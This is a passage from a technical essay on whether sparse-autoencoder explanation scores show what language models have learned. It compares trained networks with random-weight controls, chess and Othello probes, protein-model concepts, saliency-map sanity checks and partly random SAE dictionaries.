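Heap and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with ten times as much training text and got similar results, which suggests that the similarity isn't a side effect of poorly trained SAEs. They also ran Pythia-70M with five random seeds and varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents for Pythia-160M. The versions kept the same order throughout.

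They also trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with 4,096 latents instead of 131,072 (two per dimension instead of 64) and four active at a time instead of 32. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well, but their explanation scores were similar to those of the full-size SAEs. Explanation scores are therefore a poor measure of how much of the network's activity an SAE captures. The similar scores also make it less likely that the size of the large dictionaries caused their high scores.

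However, an SAE trained on only one million tokens of text scored slightly lower in the earliest layers of Pythia-1B and much lower in later ones, so the pipeline can detect when an SAE is badly undertrained. In this respect, the explanation score behaves like a measure of the SAE rather than of the underlying network.

In the original 2025 version of their paper, Heap and colleagues wrote that their results suggest SAEs offer limited insight into the computations a network has learned. In the revised version, they concluded more narrowly that high average scores are insufficient proof of learned computations. The narrower claim fits the evidence better because the latents of trained and random networks differ in other ways.

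### What the random-embedding control rules out

The control's near-chance scores suggest that layout cues in fuzzing probably did not alone produce the high scores of the trained and random networks. The same software placed the marks in the control, so a scorer that simply answered according to their number or position should have done well there too, but the control's average was 0.49. This is an inference, since Heap and colleagues did not test for mark cues directly. It could be wrong because the strength of some cues depends on how a latent's activity is spread over an excerpt, and that spread may have been different in the control.

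Some of the printed explanations score highly but do not match their latents' examples, which is a reason for caution about the scores. One latent from a re-randomized network has the explanation "Polite expressions of gratitude", but its examples mark the letters "cou" in "couple" and in the French words "Parcourez" and "Découvrir". Its AUROC is 0.946. For a latent in the step-0 network, the explanation describes past-tense verbs, but the examples mark "Sant" in "Santorini" and "Santini", and the AUROC is 0.923. This also happens in the trained network, where one latent responds to "Kre" at the start of surnames, but its explanation is about words that begin with "Re". Its AUROC is 0.961.

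These explanations may fit other examples that the explainer was given. The scorer could also be relying on repetition. If it is given several excerpts together, and "cou" is marked in some and unrelated words are marked in the others, it could select the repeated fragment as the right one with little use of the explanation. The random-embedding control can't rule this out, because its latents rarely fire on the same token twice.

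Paulo and colleagues' scorer did little better than guessing with randomly chosen explanations, which is some evidence against the repetition theory. But their latents came from a trained network, and such latents are less likely to activate on only one word. Shuffling the explanations for Heap and colleagues' random networks would settle the question.

In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that several interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the scoring pipeline could explain part of it. This account is second-hand, and the commenter doesn't say which part of the pipeline the researchers meant.

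### Token-distribution entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of random networks were simpler than those of trained ones, even though their scores were similar. To measure this, they looked at how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. Take the examples on which a latent is most active, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The token-distribution entropy is

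$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t.$$

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has $p_t = 1$ for that token, so its entropy is 0. If its activation is split evenly between two tokens, the entropy is log 2, and if it is split evenly among a hundred, the entropy is log 100. The values in the paper appear to be on a smaller scale, since even latents that fire on many different words have an entropy of only about 0.5. The authors may have divided by a maximum.

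In the trained network, entropy rises with depth. In the printed examples from Pythia-6.9B, it averages 0.14 in layers 0 to 12 and 0.52 in layers 16 to 28. The three random networks stay between 0.07 and 0.16 in both halves, because their latents respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The control's entropy is high in both halves, at 0.56 and 0.52, because its network can't identify repeated tokens.

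High entropy alone is therefore not a sign of an abstract latent, since many latents in the random control networks have it too. In those networks, latents with higher entropy, which respond to more tokens, tend to have lower explanation scores. This relationship is weaker in the trained network, which also has latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents fire on many different words that have something in common.

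One of them, in layer 16, seems to respond to house numbers in European addresses, such as the 8 in "Largo Augusto 8, 20122 Milano", and similar numbers in Austrian, Swiss and German addresses. Its entropy is 0.41 and its AUROC is 0.957. Recognizing a house number takes more than the current token, because the number 8 also appears in many places that are not addresses. The latent's explanation describes numbers used as identifiers in formal documents and academic papers and doesn't mention addresses, so the high score is a poor measure of how specific the latent is.

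The printed examples also show how the averages can hide the difference:

| Entropy | Trained: latents | Trained: average AUROC | Random: latents | Random: average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 7 | 0.93 | 46 | 0.87 |
| Above 0.3 | 9 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.64 |
| All | 16 | 0.85 | 48 | 0.86 |

The trained network scores higher in both groups but not overall, because more than half of its latents are in the group that is harder to explain. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The harder group has only two random latents, too few to establish the size of the gap, but the example shows why a plain average is a poor way to compare the networks. Four of the 16 trained latents have both an entropy above 0.3 and an AUROC above 0.8. None of the 48 random latents or the 16 control latents does.

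This agrees with what Bricken and colleagues found when they separated single-token latents from the rest. The two studies used different scores, randomized the weights differently, and examined networks of very different depths, so the pattern is unlikely to depend on any one of these choices.

Entropy is still a crude measure of abstraction because it counts tokens, not meanings. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that mainly responded to "the", each in a different kind of text, such as physics or mathematics. These would all have an entropy close to zero, like a latent that fires on every "the", even though they depend on context that a random network would be unlikely to pick out so neatly. Sorting latents by entropy would therefore group some of what the trained network has learned with the simplest latents of a random one. One word can also have several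 tokens, such as "Black" and "black", which raises a latent's entropy without making it more abstract. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and ask for better measures.

### Board games with known positions

Random networks do much worse when researchers decide beforehand what a latent should represent. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small transformers trained to predict moves in chess and Othello. Their only input is a list of moves, but the chess model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without tracking where the pieces are.

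The researchers could calculate the true position after every move, so they had a complete list of facts to look for. Chess has 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128. The researchers trained SAEs on the models' activations after the sixth of eight layers and scored the SAEs in two ways.

The first measure, coverage, asks whether the dictionary has a good latent for each fact:

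$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(i, t; g).$$

*G* is the list of facts. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well latent *i* predicts fact *g* when the latent counts as "on" above a threshold *t*. The formula takes the best latent's score for each fact and averages these scores over all facts.

The second measure, board reconstruction, is how well the latents recover the whole position. The researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that predict a fact with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, they took a fact to be true whenever one of its latents fired, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting board. The table gives the best results for each method. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from the correct answers, so its score shows how much information about the board the trained network's activations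 contain.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap is very large, especially for reconstruction, even though the trained network's SAEs have simple latents too. Karvonen and colleagues note that many of these SAEs' latents reflect uninteresting properties of the input, such as the presence of certain tokens. An explanation score would probably reward these latents, but they help little in working out where the pieces are.

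In this test, the researchers read the activations only at the token just before White's move. In "2. Nf3", for example, that token is part of the move number and contains no information about any piece, so a latent that only recognizes the current token can't help. Detecting that a knight is on f3 requires finding the move that put it there and checking that nothing has moved or captured it since.

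The random network may do a little better in Othello because each token there is the square where a player has just placed a disc. A latent that detects the last move therefore correctly identifies one disc on the board. With *n* discs on the board, identifying one of them and no others gives an F1 score of 2/(*n* + 1). This averages about 0.085 over a game as the board fills up, and the random network scored 0.08. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that detecting the last move could account for all the information about the board in the random network's latents.

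Coverage separates the networks less sharply than board reconstruction does because a high coverage score is easier to get by chance. For every fact, coverage takes the best of several thousand latents, and a latent that fires often will get a fair F1 score on any fact that is usually true. Chance matters less in board reconstruction because a latent has to be right 95% of the time and then predict the same fact in new games.

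Reconstruction scores can also be inflated by pieces that haven't moved. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points to a chess result from layer 1, where reconstruction reaches 0.52 if pieces on their starting squares count, even though linear probes find little information about the board. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so a latent that only signals the opening can predict many of them correctly. Part of the trained network's 0.85 may come from this shortcut. The random network scores only 0.01, which shows that its latents don't provide the same shortcut. The gap between the networks is therefore still due to training, but it may overstate how much the latents reveal about the position.

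### Proteins and their amino acids

The same contrast appears in a protein model. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, which learns from protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, of which there are 20 standard kinds. They used the smallest version, which has six layers and 8 million weights, and compared the SAE latents with 433 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labeled parts of proteins. The concepts include binding sites and structural domains, which are larger sections of a protein with a characteristic shape or function.

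Simon and Zou adapted the F1 score because a latent may respond to only a small part of a large domain. One of their latents fires on two positions in a family of proteins called tyrosine recombinases. It was right every time it fired, but its ordinary recall was only 0.011 because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long. They calculated precision for each amino acid but recall for each domain, so a domain counts as found if the latent fires anywhere inside it. This raised the latent's recall to 1.

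The trained model had up to 2,548 latents in a layer with an F1 score above 0.5 for at least one concept, both in the data used to match latents to concepts and in held-out data. No latents met this criterion in a model with shuffled weights.

But the shuffled model did have hundreds of latents that strongly tracked a single kind of amino acid. These are the protein counterpart of the "trainers" latent, and an explainer could describe them well. They fail the Swiss-Prot test because their precision is low. A latent that fires on every glycine, a common amino acid, will fire somewhere in almost any large domain, so its recall is high. But most glycines are outside any given domain, so most of the latent's activations are too.

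The board-game and protein tests therefore separate trained from random networks because they require a latent to match a particular fact that the current token usually doesn't reveal. A latent can get a good explanation score by following any pattern that someone can describe. If the explainer can choose the concept after seeing the latent, "fires on glycine" is as good an answer as "fires on this binding site".

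The list also limits the tests, because they can only find what is on it. Swiss-Prot concepts account for less than 20% of the latents in ESM-2, and Simon and Zou used automated explanations to describe the rest. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their results depend on which facts they thought to include. Natural language has no complete list, which is one reason researchers still use explanation scores.

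For language models, a random network is easier to produce than a complete list of concepts. Comparing against one takes modest compute by the standards of the field. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one GPU for each version of Pythia-6.9B, and about one hour for each version of the two smallest models. The comparison should show scores for single-token latents separately from the rest, because a single average can make a trained network look no better than a random one.

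## Why untrained networks yield explainable features

Even an untrained network turns the same word into much the same vector every time. This alone could account for most of the high scores that random networks get.

### One vector per word

Before training, each token's embedding is a random vector, but a fixed one, and the residual stream carries it upward. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token *t* and $o_\ell$ is the output of layer ℓ, the stream after *L* layers is

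$$h_L = e_t + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} o_\ell.$$

The outputs of random layers need not hide the token. One part of each layer, the MLP, processes each position separately, so similar inputs give similar outputs. The other part, attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens. With small random weights, attention comes close to taking a plain average, and the average of many unrelated vectors is short. For 100 random vectors of length 1, it has a length of about 0.1. The context therefore adds fairly little, and the stream at "papers" looks similar from one text to the next. (With larger random weights, attention can be more selective, so this argument is only approximate.)

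An SAE can easily pick out such a vector. The residual stream of Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.016, compared with 1 for a vector and itself. Among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, the closest accidental match to a given token would have a dot product of only about 0.07. A latent that stores the vector for "papers" and has a threshold of 0.5 would therefore fire only on "papers".

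SAE training rewards sparse features, and text already has them. Each position holds one token, so the property "this token is 'papers'" is false at almost every position. The SAEs that Heap and colleagues trained on Pythia-6.9B had enough latents to assign one to every token in the vocabulary and still have most left over.

One latent in layer 4 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B fits this account well. It fires on "papers" in a text about abrasives, an advertisement for proofreading and a list of documents a driver should carry. Its activations are 5.72, 5.69 and 5.66, respectively. A latent in one of the re-randomized networks fires on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Another fires on "Christian" in Hans Christian Andersen's name and in a remark about Christian leaders.

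The explainer's sentence for the "papers" latent mentions academic papers, court documents, and tasks such as writing and research. The explainer learned these uses from its own training, and the random network does not distinguish between them. But as with "trainers", naming the right word is enough for a good score.

Token identity may not fully explain these features, though. If SAEs on a random network recovered one vector per token, separate training runs should find the same vectors. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares SAEs that differed only in their random seed. It counts a latent as reappearing in another run if that run has a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. In layer 7 of the trained GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing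 in at most 5%. In a randomly initialized GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, yet latents could still get high detection scores.

Dictionary size may be part of the reason. These SAEs had 16,384 latents for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, so they couldn't give every token its own latent, and different runs could group tokens differently. They also kept the 64 most active latents at each position, while a pure token detector needs only one, so the extra latents had to describe something else. An unstable latent can still reflect real structure. In a synthetic test by the same researchers, features that all lay in one plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because the SAEs found the plane but divided it differently in each run.

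### Preserving sparse structure or adding to it

Heap and colleagues propose two more general hypotheses. One is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. The other is that random layers make their input sparser, or even create sparse structure where there was none.

The argument for preservation is short. Suppose an activation vector is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

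where *z* lists the strengths of many features, most of them near zero, the columns of *D* are the features' directions, and ε is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

This has the same form as before, with the same features in *z* but different directions for them. An SAE that could find the features in *x* can in principle find them in *Wx* too, as long as *W* doesn't map different directions close together, which large random matrices rarely do. Token identity is the extreme case, where *z* has one entry per token and exactly one entry is 1.

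Real layers also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues ran toy experiments with small random MLPs. In one, they drew 10,000 samples of three features from a Lomax distribution, set so that half of the values are below 1 and one in a hundred is above 99. They then projected the three features into two dimensions. The points formed three arms, because a sample with one huge value lies close to the line along that feature's direction. After the points passed through a random two-layer MLP, the arms were still there, with fewer points between them.

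The arms' survival is unsurprising. The MLP's nonlinear step (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero, so apart from small constant offsets, doubling the network's input doubles its output. A line of points running out from the origin therefore becomes another such line. However, the output for two features together is generally not the sum of the outputs for each alone, so the picture mainly shows what happens when one feature dominates.

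In a larger experiment, Heap and colleagues used data with 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. They also generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation, which contains no features. They passed both through a random MLP and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. SAEs trained on the inputs could recover the true features almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was right and there were enough latents. The MLP's outputs have no known true features, so the researchers instead measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given quality of reconstruction.

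Before the MLP, SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the data with features than to reconstruct the noise, but after it the difference was small. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that random MLPs produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe, a published set of 400,000, were also easier to reconstruct sparsely than matching noise, though by a smaller margin than the toy data. Both the word vectors and their matching noise became easier to reconstruct sparsely after a random MLP.

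There is a plausible mechanism for this. A two-layer MLP computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\,v_j,$$

which is a sum of fixed directions $v_j$ with about half of the coefficients set to zero. This is the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, although an SAE sets far more of them to zero. But there is also a duller possibility. Random matrices stretch some directions more than others, so the outputs may vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and an SAE can then reconstruct them with less activity even if there are no features to find. The Gaussian controls had the mean and variance of the inputs, so they don't rule this out. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence of recovered features, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in a synthetic test.

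Heap and colleagues leave open which hypothesis matters more in random transformers, but preservation seems the better candidate for explaining the explanation scores. Sparsity alone doesn't make a latent explainable, because a latent that fires rarely on noise will fire on texts with nothing in common. An explainer needs a link between the activations and the text, and in a random network that link must come from the tokens and their order. The near-chance scores of the random-embedding control are consistent with this, but its layers were trained, so it doesn't test what random layers do to noise.

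The toy experiments also omit repetition, which may be the most important factor. Each GloVe vector appears once in the data, while a transformer processing ordinary text receives the same embedding for "the" many thousands of times.

### Is the score wrong, or the inference?

One reading of these results is that explanation scores fail as a measure. In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues argued that a technique for understanding what a model has learned should distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, but the scores often don't.

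The untrained network does compute something, and "fires on the word 'papers'" is a correct description of the latent. The mistake is to infer from this that the network has learned about documents. The revised paper is closer to this view. It says that high scores may reflect simple structure, in the data or the architecture, that random weights preserve.

This reply works better for the latents than for the explanations. The explanation for the "papers" latent is about written documents, but one of that latent's three strongest examples is about sandpaper. Another latent marks "cou" in "couple", and its high-scoring explanation, which is about polite expressions of gratitude, is hard to defend as a true description of anything the network computes.

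A high explanation score can mislead in two ways. First, the explanation may be too broad, which better test items could show without any random network. If the "papers" latent really tracked written documents, it should also fire on "essays" and "reports". Second, the explanation may be accurate and deserve its score even though the regularity it describes didn't come from training, which only a control can show.

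### An older dispute about saliency maps

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers several years earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most for a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, which makes the maps look cleaner.

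In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

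Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Some other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized many layers, but the signs of the pixel values no longer matched those in the original maps.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet its output can look like a convincing saliency map. They also showed how a network with one random layer can produce this effect. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes. The edges in the map come from the image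 and the architecture, much as "papers" comes from the text and the embedding table.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images can decide the result. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image contains one digit on an empty background. A random network will respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too. Similar maps from the two networks may then both be correct, so their similarity is not evidence against the method.

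They designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one would have to differ. In one, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. On tasks like this, the method passed the test it had failed before. The evidence is mostly example images, but it is enough to show that the earlier failure depended partly on the task.

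Words like "papers" play the same role for explanation scores as a lone digit does for saliency maps. A trained network should also have latents that recognize particular words, so similar scores for these latents in trained and random networks would not be surprising. The equivalent of the espresso task is a test whose answer can't be determined from the current token alone. Karvonen and colleagues used chess positions for such a test, and the random network did very badly.

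Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. One concerns the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues partly relied on SSIM, an index that includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. Such a method would pass with an excellent result, although its maps would be useless.

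The other objection is that randomizing weights doesn't erase everything a network does. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The output has approximately the form

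$$f(x) = A(x;\theta) + B(x),$$

where only *A* depends on the randomized weights θ. A faithful map should partly stay the same, because *B* does. A method could score better on the test only by becoming less faithful.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with one that blurs the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation did well on the blurring test and clearly beat several gradient methods that had done better under randomization. Binder and colleagues agree with Adebayo and colleagues that a map should respond to changes in the model. But they conclude that randomization can show only whether a method depends on the weights at all, and can't rank the methods that do.

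The residual stream is a skip connection too, and the token's embedding corresponds to *B*, so good descriptions of a trained and a random transformer should have something in common. Binder and colleagues suggest removing the part that passes through the skip connection before comparing maps. For explanation scores, one could similarly subtract what a lookup table of tokens already predicts.

Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image. If the map stays the same whatever the weights are, the method doesn't depend on the weights. Heap and colleagues instead compared the average scores of different sets of latents, with different explanations. These averages can match even if every explanation has changed, so equal scores are much weaker evidence that the method doesn't depend on the model.

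### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical framework for such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found statistically significant activity. They had tested many locations without correcting for how many would look active by chance.

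The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it against networks that lack the mechanism in question. Researchers calculate some measure of fit, *T*, for the real network and then for *B* randomized ones. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized networks with } T \ge T_{\text{real}}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With only one randomized network it is 0.5, so a single network can reveal a problem but can't establish statistical significance by this method.

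The researchers compared linear probes on BERT with probes on randomized networks, using 100 randomized networks for each test. Probes on every layer of BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative much more accurately than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The researchers stress that the other layers still contain this information. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives the random layers.

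In another test, they predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on the places' names. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. After the embeddings had passed through all of the model's layers with random weights, the resulting activations still accounted for about 38%, so random layers in a real transformer preserved most of this information and added none. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the last layer the gap between trained and random layers was far larger than chance would produce.

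Which network to compare against depends on the question:

| Comparison network | What a higher score for the trained network would suggest |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training contributed something |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The trained layers contributed something beyond the embeddings |
| One block of layers random | That block matters |
| Partly trained network | Later training contributed something |

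Beating a fully random network is, in the paper's words, "a low bar." It shows that the architecture, the text and the scoring pipeline can't produce the whole score without training, but not that the explanation is the only one that fits or that later layers use the feature. If the trained network fails to beat the random one, we can't infer learning from a high score. That failure doesn't show that the trained network learned nothing, or that its latents are as simple as the random network's.

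The same formula gives a rough p-value for a single latent's score if random latents replace random networks. Of the 48 random latents from Pythia-6.9B, 37 scored above 0.8, so a trained latent that scores 0.8 has a p-value of at least 38/49, or about 0.78.

The trained latent that responds to house numbers in European addresses scored 0.957. It fires on many tokens, so the fair comparison is with random latents that also do. Only two of the 48 random latents qualify, and both scored lower. The result is still inconclusive, because 1/3 is the lowest p-value possible with two comparisons. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 such latents, and at that rate researchers would have to score several hundred random latents to find them.

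## Scores for dictionaries with random parts

A random-network control shows how much of a score the text alone can produce. It gives little evidence about whether an SAE on a trained network has found anything, because the SAE in that control still trains normally. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. Their main result is an average explanation score of 0.87 for partly random dictionaries, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. How concerning this is depends on which part was random, because the explanation score uses only the encoder.

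### Three partly random dictionaries

The controls differ in what the SAE is still allowed to learn:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent's decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and the encoder trains as usual.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder directions keep their random values, and the decoder trains as usual. Each latent fires when the activation vector extends unusually far in some random direction.
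- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, everything trains, but no decoder direction may turn so far that its cosine similarity with its random start drops below 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these dictionaries and ordinary ones on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text took about 12 hours on one GPU. Most of the results are for two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

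There were also two kinds of random start. One draws every direction with equal probability, and the other matches the covariance of the network's real activations, so its directions lean towards those in which the activations vary most. The main results use whichever start worked better for each control. For the frozen decoder this was usually the second, so its "random" directions usually contain some information about the trained network.

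### The scores

For the explanation test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 latents at random from each dictionary, leaving out those that almost never fire. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each latent based on up to 15 of the texts on which the latent fires most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict whether the latent fires on each of 100 new texts, 50 on which it does and 50 random ones on which it does not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

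With the BatchTopK design, the ordinary dictionary averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Many of the best latents in the partly random dictionaries had fairly abstract explanations, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

A gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Korznikov and colleagues report the spread over several runs for their other tests, but the explanation scores come from a single run. The section on settings gives a minimum reliable difference of 0.016, but that was measured on another SAE with 1,000 latents, and it would be larger with 200. The test is also unlikely to show a difference in how specific the latents are, because the negatives are random texts.

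The frozen encoder did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Even if all of those had been perfect and all the others had scored exactly 0.7, the average would have been

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79,$$

and the true figure must be lower. By the same reasoning, an average of 0.90 requires at least two thirds of the ordinary dictionary's latents to score above 0.7. A score above 0.7 is therefore at least 2.2 times as likely for a latent with a trained encoder as for one with a random encoder. For the random networks in Heap and colleagues' printed examples, the corresponding ratio for scores above 0.8 was about 0.8, so here the explanation score does separate the trained system from its control.

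Lucky guessing in the test explains little of the 30%, because someone who guesses on 100 texts will score 0.5 give or take 0.05, so hardly any latent would pass 0.7 that way. The likely reason is that each latent fires so rarely. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about one token in 460, and those tokens lie at the extreme end of its random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences at the extreme end of a random direction in BERT often share a topic, because the network places similar sentences close together. The same thing probably explains the frozen encoder's good latents. One of them responds to names of sports teams, probably because the network learned something about sports teams and a random direction happened to point towards them.

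If 30% holds for the whole dictionary, about 22,000 of its latents would score above 0.7. So a high score for one hand-picked latent is weak evidence that SAE training found anything, even though the average scores for trained and random encoders differ greatly.

A retrieval experiment led to a similar conclusion about random encoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to find matching items in formal mathematics, computer code, knowledge graphs and biomedical vocabularies, and gives more weight to latents that fire rarely. Rare, sparse codes might be enough for this by themselves, so the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072) and the same sparsity. They decided beforehand to drop the paper's main claim if the random encoder came close to the trained one on at least 8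 of 16 tasks.

The trained encoder scored significantly higher than the random encoder in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other, which involved the programming language C#. Scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which equal 1 if the right item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On formal mathematics, the trained encoder led by 0.10 to 0.55. The random encoder also did worse than the network's plain activation vectors on every task, so converting the vectors into random sparse codes lost information needed for the matching.

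### Frozen in the wrong place

In the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen dictionaries, the encoder trains freely. For Gemma-2-2B, training can use all of the encoder's roughly 170 million weights to find patterns in the activations, so it should not be surprising that the latents have sensible explanations.

Korznikov and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They say their results challenge "the notion that high interpretability reflects meaningful feature learning" and suggest that high scores come from statistical patterns in the data. But the encoder still learns when only the decoder is frozen. Freezing the encoder is the direct control for a claim about firing patterns, and it lowers the scores.

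The result does count against a different claim, that a latent's decoder direction is the feature itself. Researchers often treat it that way when they add the direction to the residual stream to steer the model, or compare it with other directions to see which features are related. A latent whose direction has stayed within 37 degrees of a random vector can have an explanation score of 0.88, so the score is no evidence that the direction means what the explanation says. Chanin showed the same thing more simply by shuffling the decoder, which left the explanation score unchanged.

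Korznikov and colleagues' other explanation is that a large dictionary will contain some matches by chance. That doesn't fit this test, which averages over 200 randomly drawn latents. A large dictionary can still affect the score by making each latent rarer and its examples more alike.

### How random is "near random"?

The soft-frozen dictionary had the highest explanation score of the controls and did best at editing the model, and much of the argument therefore depends on it. Korznikov and colleagues describe its decoder as nearly fixed and say it succeeds through "vanishingly small adjustments", but a cosine of 0.8 allows more movement than this description suggests.

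Let $d_0$ be a latent's random start and let $u$ be any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The latent may move to

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u.$$

This vector also has length 1. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with $u$ is 0.6. Now compare this with what chance can do. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the best match to a given direction among 73,728 random vectors has a cosine of about

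$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 73{,}728}{2{,}304}} \approx 0.10.$$

So every soft-frozen latent can move about six times closer to a feature at right angles to its starting direction than the closest vector in a purely random dictionary would be.

Several latents can also combine to approximate $u$. If five of them turn towards $u$ and fire together with equal strength, their shared part adds up while their random parts mostly cancel, so their sum has a cosine of about 0.86 with $u$. A soft-frozen dictionary has 160 latents active at a time, which is more than enough to represent learned directions this way, but no one has checked whether it does.

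Korznikov and colleagues support their reading with a probability bound. They ask how likely it is that an arbitrary feature direction has a cosine of at least τ = 0.8 with any of the *m* random starts in *n* dimensions:

$$P \le m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2} \approx 5\times 10^{-316}.$$

The calculation is right, but it only rules out a latent that points exactly at the feature. Partial alignment, such as a cosine of 0.6, is still almost certainly possible, because any latent that starts within 90 degrees of the feature can reach it, and about half of the dictionary starts that close.

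The reconstructions suggest that SAEs benefit substantially from this freedom. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. For BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, starting from directions drawn uniformly at random, it was 0.430 with the decoder fully frozen, 0.785 with the decoder soft-frozen and 0.852 with no restriction. Letting the directions turn by up to 37 degrees closed 84% of the gap between the frozen and unrestricted decoders. In the other five combinations of layer and design, it closed between 80% and 84%.

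The best reply to this objection is an ablation in which Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.90 and 0.95, but it covers the probing and editing tests, not explanation scores. A stricter limit also weakens partial alignment without removing it. Even at 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of 0.31 with any direction at right angles to its starting direction, which is three times the best match expected by chance.

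### Do ordinary SAEs stay near their random start?

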